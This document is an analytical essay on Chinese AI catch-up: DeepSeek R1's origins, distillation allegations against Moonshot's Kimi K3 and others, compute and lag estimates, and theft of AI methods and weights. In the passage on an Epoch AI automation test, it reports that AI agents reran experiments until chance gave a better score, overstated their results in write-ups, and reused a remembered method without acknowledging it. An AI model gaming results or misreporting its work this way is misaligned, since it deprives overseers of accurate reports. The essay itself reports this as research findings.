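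DeepSeek had most of the components before o1 appeared, including the algorithm, which it had published in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its position resembled that of the Soviet designers in March 1954, who had already discussed a two-stage bomb when the Bravo test showed that some such method worked. OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek a reason to apply its algorithm on a much larger scale, but no instructions for doing so. The R1 paper reports that DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, and that neither worked well. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or the other. After R1, developers could skip both experiments, and within weeks several groups had repeated the R1-Zero result on small models.

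### The compute behind each model

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. It calls the second figure speculative. A standard approximation, with six operations for each active parameter and each piece of text, reproduces most of the R1 figure. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

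6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

So most of R1's compute went into the base model. The estimate for o1 likewise assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little. The tenfold gap is therefore mainly between V3-Base and GPT-4o, and it is almost no evidence of which company used less compute to teach its model to reason.

DeepSeek later reported that the final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had needed. Neither number includes the earlier experiments, but they help explain the speed. DeepSeek needed a new base model anyway, and once it had one, it could add reasoning with a couple of weeks of computing.

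### Whether R1 learned from American models

OpenAI explained R1 differently. It accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning and training on the result, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* If so, DeepSeek had taken a secret as well as seen a demonstration. A few thousand stolen chains of thought would have suited the first stage of R1's training.

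DeepSeek denied copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included web pages containing answers from those models. Such pages are hard to avoid. DeepSeek also reported that the same kind of reinforcement learning improved a small mathematics model from Alibaba. That model was released before o1, so its training data can't have included o1's reasoning.

In September 2026 three US security agencies sided with OpenAI. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek of an organised campaign since at least late 2024, one of several by Chinese companies. They name twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The table compares the public release dates of these models with those of the first R1 (20 January 2025) and a revised R1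 (28 May 2025).

| Model in the advisory | Public release | Out before the first R1? | Out before the revised R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Possibly | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
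| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At most three of the twelve could have contributed to the first R1, and four appeared too late even for the revised version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant "R1 and V3" loosely, to include later updates, since DeepSeek was still releasing new versions of V3 in late 2025. That would make the list more plausible, but less relevant to how DeepSeek developed R1.

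o1 is missing from the list, although it is the model whose hidden reasoning would have been most useful. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not produce reasoning of that kind. The advisory does accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning, but the particular skills it lists are mostly others, such as legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as a coach. Outputs of that sort would have suited the 200,000 general examples in R1's third stage better than the reinforcement learning that raised its mathematics scores.

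Interconnects gives a technical reason to doubt that distillation could have replaced that learning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its own attempts rather than use another model's, and generating them takes most of the compute. Reasoning copied from another model can give it a better starting point, and imitation alone sometimes works well. But R1-Zero reached 71% on AIME without copied reasoning to start from, and other groups have reproduced the effect.

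DeepSeek may well have used OpenAI's outputs, and the NSA, CISA and FBI may hold evidence they have not published. But the first R1 would probably have been nearly as good at mathematics without those outputs, though perhaps less polished or slightly later. The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading. They object that it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, and it also leaves out all of DeepSeek's earlier research, as the company said when it published the figure.

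### The "four minute mile" effect

Epoch AI uses both R1 and RoseTTAFold as evidence for a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same and leads them to put in much more effort. The name comes from Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Landy had already run several miles in just over four minutes and two seconds, so the comparison suits laboratories that were already close, such as Baker's and DeepSeek, better than it suits beginners.

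Wiener's argument applies here on a shorter timescale. Seeing a result achieved mainly changes what a company chooses to spend its compute on. Before o1, a developer that put thousands of chips into reinforcement learning risked getting nothing for them, but afterwards the main risk was falling behind by not doing so.

Epoch AI doubts that the effect can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A company that learns of a new method still has to run experiments to find out which version works. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could just copy the leaders' results. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish as much as DeepSeek does.

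Training time also limits how quickly a company can catch up. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. DeepSeek largely avoided this delay because it could add reasoning to a finished base model. An idea that changed how developers train the base model would take longer to copy, even if it were simple.

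Release dates are also only a rough guide to how long copying takes. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reimplemented o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out five months later. If the rumour is true, most of those months went into turning a working method into a product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was probably further behind than the four months between the two releases.

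### A test with the method hidden

Nobody can test when DeepSeek would have built R1 if OpenAI hadn't announced o1, but researchers can hide a known method from an AI model and ask it to find one as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by Epoch AI. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, and compared their improvement with the one SDPO's human inventors had achieved.

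The first two agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not learned about SDPO in training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when compared at equal running time. Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

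Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

Knowing the method therefore seems to have helped, but less than one might expect for a technique with a published description. If anything, the comparison between models exaggerates the benefit, because the newer models were also more capable in general. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is fairer, since only the knowledge changed, and even with the paper Fable 5 did not reach SDPO's score. This is only one task, though, and human researchers might make better use of a paper than these agents did.

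The test also can't measure how much a demonstration helps by itself. To measure that, Owen and Bye would have had to tell some agents only that a gain of SDPO's size was possible and compare them with agents who weren't told this. Fable 5.1's failure suggests that knowing it was possible might not have been enough. Fable 5.1 had good reason to believe that SDPO worked, but when its own version failed, it dropped the method instead of finding the fault. A rival with a stolen description of SDPO could have skipped the search for the idea, but it would still have needed compute for experiments and researchers who could tell a bad method from a bad implementation.

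## Kimi K3 and the training of Chinese models on American outputs

OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's R1 was the first of several. During 2026 American companies and the US government accused six Chinese developers of training models on answers from American ones. The dispute came to centre on Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July. If the accusers are right, these developers not only knew that such models could be built but could also keep using the American models while they copied them.

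### What a paid interface gives away

Developers usually sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers pay to send in text and receive replies. To distil a model through its API, a follower asks it a great many questions, discards the poor replies and trains its own model to predict the good ones.

Before writing each word, a language model gives a probability to every word it might write. Suppose it gives "rose" 60%, "grew" 30% and "climbed" 10%, and then writes "rose". In distillation as computer scientists defined it in 2015, the student model learns to match all of these probabilities. An API customer sees only the word "rose", so a student trained on API replies learns less from each example. For this reason Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects essay, prefers to call the API version "synthetic data".

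Customers also don't get the weights, the training data or any account of the leader's methods, and they often see only a summary of the model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives some idea of how much the reasoning matters. It trained a very small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on output from models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested it on school arithmetic. The small model solved under 1% of the problems before training, 3% after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked solutions. On harder mathematics, the worked solutions raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%, presumably because such a small model could not follow them. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version.

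Followers therefore try to recover the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's prompts asked the Claude model to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Followers can also use the leader's model to grade their own model's work or to write practice problems for it.

No atomic programme could learn from a rival's bomb the way an AI company can train on the outputs of a rival's model. The closest equivalent to those outputs was fallout, which taught Soviet scientists little about how the American bombs worked. Chinese designers had to argue over a single figure from a Soviet adviser, whereas a company with API access can ask the same question a thousand times in different words and return when the leader releases a better model. But the company collects only examples of what the model does, while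 Fuchs gave Kurchatov a description of how the bomb worked.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this restriction. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 more accounts, as the Reuters journalist Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

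| Company | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, inoffensive replies on political subjects |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |
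| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million, between 22 April and 5 June | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |

All of these numbers come from the accuser. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

As evidence, Anthropic cited matching internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests, and said other companies had seen the same users on their own services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

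That is fairly good evidence that the companies were using Claude on a large scale. The counts are a less certain measure of distillation, because the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the companies' own requests may also have had nothing to do with training, since MiniMax's engineers used Claude to write and check their software. Anthropic counters that the suspicious prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. Anthropic could also have missed some traffic, which would make the true figures higher.

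Anthropic has a commercial and a political interest in the matter. It supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive, and the limits more effective, if people knew how much of that progress came from American models. OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused foreign companies, mostly Chinese, of the same practice. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the claims "entirely baseless", The Peninsula reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

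### The five weeks between Fable 5 and K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Its network consists largely of 896 "experts", of which it uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion parameters are active at once, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot nonetheless conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both rivals, in an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

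On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes the post. DW reported in Chinese that he also accused the company of buying servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and probably using them in Thailand. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Neither man published the evidence. Traces of text from American models could also get into a model through public web pages, as DeepSeek said had happened with V3-Base.

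Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own training (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University). The ministry also complained that the Americans ignored how soon Chinese models came out after American frontier models, evidently meaning that there had been no time to copy them.

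The dates partly support that argument. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted the model, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. It was back by the day of K3's announcement, when Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, described it as the most advanced widely available model. Moonshot therefore had public access to Fable for five weeks at most. If a large training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3's base model before Fable came out.

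Five weeks would have been enough to use Fable in post-training, when developers teach a finished base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. MiniMax's 24-hour switch shows how fast a company can move once its systems are in place. Moonshot could also have been collecting answers from older Claude models for a year. So the White House claim may well be true and still not explain most of what K3 can do.

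### The advisory and the Chinese documents

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the White House in a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in Anthropic's first report. The agencies accused all six of extracting "billions of tokens", the short pieces of text that models read and write, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies had allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and used resellers known as transfer stations to hide where requests came from.

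The agencies list 18 models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, including Fable 5 for K3. The list counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and its nickname, Nano Banana, as separate models. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use. Like the impossible dates in the agencies' account of R1, these slips don't disprove the accusation, but they suggest that nobody checked the list closely.

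Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning again rejected the charges and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that she did not address any of the specific allegations, and that none of the companies was known to have responded to them either.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published in November 2026, provided evidence from the Chinese side, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using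 GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was paying for one expensive answer and using it many times.

These documents are more trustworthy than the accusations, because their writers had no reason to make Chinese companies look guilty. They show that researchers treated distillation as routine and wrote about it openly. But the projects are small, and most aimed to build cheap models for particular jobs, so they reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their best models. In its documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but does not tell companies to use American models.

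Distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and American officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of it might be intellectual property theft. Kratsios objected to fraud and concealment but called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Whether distillation is the core

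The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington believed distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

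The inference from scale is weak, because a company would spend money on distillation even if it brought only a modest improvement. Lambert tried to work out what the February figures would amount to as training data. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 ≈ 160 billion tokens
16.4 million × 25,000 ≈ 410 billion tokens

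He thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The open American model Olmo 3, which he helped build, learned from 20 billion tokens of examples at that stage. At the same rate, the campaign Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would have produced 290 to 720 billion tokens.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. At the length he assumed for each exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. The exchanges may therefore have been more useful than he thought, although in many of them DeepSeek asked Claude to mark answers, and those were probably much shorter.

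Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher model make a student model worse, so a company has to experiment to learn which answers help and how to mix them with the rest of its data. He thought Chinese companies distil largely because they are short of chips. Producing good training data takes a lot of computing, and an API lets them pay an American company to do some of it. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips would find that attractive even if it had no interest in the leader's secrets.

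The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wants the United States to punish the companies for fraud, but he also thinks Washington exaggerates how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and writes that Moonshot developed its own method of running many agents together. He concludes that ending the distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. This is persuasive partly because the opposite view would strengthen his case for sanctions.

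In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) gave examples of original work that made better use of scarce chips. DeepSeek had reduced the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text, and other Chinese companies had adopted its method. Moonshot had found another way to process up to a million tokens at once and trained a model whose weights took up much less memory. None of this could have come from Claude's answers, which reveal almost nothing about how the network that produced them works.

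### A several-fold gain against a tenfold gap

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to estimate how much distillation helps, starting from the gap in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. To keep up despite a gap that size, a follower has to get roughly ten times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does, and a technique that helps both equally doesn't help the follower catch up.

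Distillation looks easily good enough on some tests. On graduate-level science questions, smaller Alibaba models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output matched other models that had used several times as much training compute. On a set of mathematics problems, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. But the large difference between the two results suggests caution, since a student model can become very good at one subject while learning little else, so Epoch AI looked for cases that covered a broader range of skills.

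Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as much text. Its developers made other improvements too, so distillation reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

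These cases measure different things, one the amount of text and the other the size of the model, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI draws only the weak conclusion that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further. The remaining disadvantage would be:

remaining gap = compute gap ÷ gain from distillation

If distillation gives the follower a threefold gain, a tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of 3.3. With a sixfold gain, the upper limit from Olmo 3, it shrinks to a factor of 1.7.

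Even this may overstate how much distillation helps the follower catch up. The leaders distil too, using large models that they never release to produce training data for the ones they sell. Distillation therefore narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leaders, and Epoch AI doesn't try to subtract the gain they share.

Smaller students also benefit less. On the AIME mathematics exam, where R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A company that wants a broad copy of a frontier model therefore still needs the chips to train and run a large model, which is presumably one reason Moonshot made K3 so large.

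According to a table of models published by Epoch AI, OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which it released less than six months later. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability and GPT-5 scored 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 half a year later with about a tenth of the compute. This fits Epoch AI's doubts, which are about whether a follower can stay level with the leaders, not whether it can reach a level they have already passed. Some of the saving must have come from better methods that became available to everyone in those months, and some may have come from training on GPT-5's answers.

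### Why the follower still needs reinforcement learning

A student that only imitates finished answers has trouble with long tasks. Suppose an agent has to take 50 steps to fix a piece of software, and the student makes a mistake in 2% of them. The chance that it gets through without a mistake is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

In the other 64% of attempts, the student will at some point be in a situation caused by its own mistake. The teacher's examples help little there, because the teacher rarely made that mistake and so rarely showed how to recover from it. Reinforcement learning deals with this problem because the student learns from its own attempts, including the ones that go wrong.

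Lambert thinks the main point missing from the public argument is that the follower has to do this training itself, and Epoch AI agrees. A company needs software that can run thousands of simulated tasks at once, a reliable way to check the results, and chips to run it all. No API supplies the chips. The Chinese companies' published work shows that they have built excellent systems of this kind despite their shortage of compute.

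A leader's model can still make the process cheaper. Anthropic thinks some of the companies were collecting tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning rather than answers to imitate. It also accused DeepSeek of using Claude to mark answers against a list of criteria, which is useful when a program can't check them. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek could have done this during a live training run, because its accounts were so scattered, but it could have trained its own marking model on Claude's marks.

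### How far behind the Chinese models are

A lag in months requires a common scale, since no two companies report the same tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests by estimating a difficulty for each and a capability for each model. It also estimates a slope, which measures how sharply a test separates stronger models from weaker ones. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the approach, which in its usual form gives:

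expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so a model can have a score on the index without taking every test.

The lag is then the time since the leaders first reached the follower's score. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. K3 was announced on 16 July, which gives a lag of 5.3 months behind the first and 4.4 months behind the second. scaling01 prefers 5.3 months because K3's score was very close to that of GPT-5.3 Codex. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models gives a lag of 6.1 months.

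The table compares this with other estimates. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models. Artificial Analysis is a company whose index gives more weight to coding and work as an agent. The estimate in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* is a personal judgement by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
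|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, since 2023 | 7 months on average; 4 at the shortest and 14 at the longest |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | K3, July 2026, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 from the trend |
| scaling01 | K3, July 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 from the trend |
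| *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* | K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The most recent measured lag, K3's, is therefore about five months. SCSP's October report put K3 at 158 on the index and Fable 5 at 163. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so it would take about four months to rise five points. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. K3's preliminary ECI score supports a milder claim, because it was almost exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

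These lags are measured on the day a model comes out, when the follower is least behind. The leaders reached K3's July level in February or March, so by December K3 was nine or ten months behind. The Chinese lag would be shorter if another Chinese model has surpassed K3 since July.

Measuring the gap forward also gives a less flattering result. Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. The Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. This forward gap is longer than the backward one because American scores have been rising faster.

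A single number also leaves out large differences between subjects. K3 came first in a ranking of web page code, ahead of Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a test of research-level mathematics (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 well behind the newest American models at hacking.

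### Dividing copying from original work

Two followers could each be five months behind for different reasons. One does all its own research and is late because it has fewer chips. The other waits for each new American model, spends a month collecting its answers and then trains on them for four months. The index would give both the same lag, although only the second would be set back by losing access to the answers. SCSP warns that scores alone can't separate a follower's own progress from the benefits of distillation. A very short lag is evidence against the crudest kind of copying, because collecting answers and training on them takes time. But the lag would also be short if the follower had been copying the leader's previous model all along.

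On SCSP's approximate figures, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 points behind that November. The American agencies date the organised campaigns from "at least late 2024". Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the documented campaigns, and the gap widened again during 2025 while several of them were under way. This is some evidence against the view that distillation is the main reason the Chinese companies caught up. It isn't decisive, because smaller-scale distillation could have started well before the end of 2024, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns.

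scaling01 tried to find the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese companies began to improve faster than the American ones between August and October 2025. That fits the agencies' dates for the campaigns by Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. But scaling01 does not trust the method, and lists other explanations. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, companies may have trained specifically for the skills that this index rewards, and the two fastest Chinese companies may have been lucky.

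A more promising approach is to judge the base model and the post-training separately. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's base model was about eight months behind the frontier, based on how well K3 does when it answers without reasoning first. Mowshowitz puts the whole model about six months behind and concludes that its post-training was closer to the frontier than its base, partly because of distillation. Distillation would have its largest effect in post-training, especially since Fable was available for so short a time. But post-training also includes Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, so the two-month difference can't be credited to distillation alone.

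K3's weakness at hacking may be another clue that Moonshot trained it on Fable's answers. Anthropic designed Fable to refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's coding answers would have seen few examples of attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Yet K3 helped the government testers with attacks without objecting. If Moonshot did train it on Fable's answers, it must have removed the refusals first or trained K3 to stop refusing later. It is just as possible that Moonshot put little effort into hacking because its customers wanted web pages and office work.

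## Theft of AI secrets and model weights

The closest AI counterpart to Fuchs would be an employee who passed a leading developer's unpublished training methods to a rival, since distillation doesn't reveal those methods. Unlike an atomic spy, an AI spy could also steal the finished product by copying a model's weights.

### Methods and weights

Someone who steals an AI method is roughly where the Soviet designers were in 1945, when they had a description of a working bomb but no plutonium. The thief still needs chips, data and people who can get the method to work. But the method stays useful for some time, because the thief can apply it to each new model and improve on it, as Khariton's group had improved on the American design by 1951.

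Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, except that the thief can copy them without limit, and they lose value as the leader trains better models.

| | Stolen method | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anything from a sentence to thousands of pages | A few terabytes for a large model |
| Who could take it | Anyone who understands it | Anyone who can reach the file |
| What the thief still needs | Chips, data and skill to train a model | Chips to run the model |
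| When it stops being useful | When rivals find the same method or a better one | When the thief's own models are as good |

The size of the file gives developers one defence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes if each fills one byte. On a connection that carries 100 million bytes a second, copying them takes under eight hours:

2.8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 28,000 seconds

If the developer lets only a million bytes a second leave the building, the same theft takes 32 days, which gives the developer much more time to notice it. Such a limit doesn't protect a method that an employee can remember.

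### What a thief could do with weights alone

With enough chips, the thief could run the model privately, with no account for the developer to close. A little more training could remove the model's refusals, so that it would help with attacks. The thief could also distil the model far more thoroughly than a paying customer can, because anyone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next word and the model's full reasoning.

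Selling access would be less rewarding. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, unless the stolen model was not otherwise for sale. Stolen weights also come without the data and rewards used in training, or any record of failed experiments. A thief might work out some of this by probing the model, but would learn little about how to build the next one. Moonshot, for example, lets anyone download K3's weights, which are enough to run K3 but not to repeat Moonshot's work.

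The value of stolen weights can be measured by how long the thief would otherwise have taken to reach the same level. If Chinese models match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, as scaling01's trend implies, a Chinese company that stole its weights on release in April 2026 would have gained 11 months, and a theft three months earlier, during testing, would have gained 14. This is why The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats theft of internal models as the real danger. The thief would have to steal again to keep the advantage, but Banerjee expects companies to tighten security after a theft.

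### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

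In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the trade-secret counts, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities belonging to a Chinese investment group. By then Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

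Ding's case is not much like Fuchs's. Prosecutors said that he took information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip blueprints. This information is closer to drawings of an enrichment plant than to the design of a bomb. His company would still have needed a factory to make the chips and the money to buy thousands of them. US authorities arrested him in March 2024, within about three months of his resignation, and there is no public sign that he built anything. But he was able to keep copying files for about a year, even though he was not a very capable thief.

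### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and technical progress. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company who was not authorized to attend meetings in the room.

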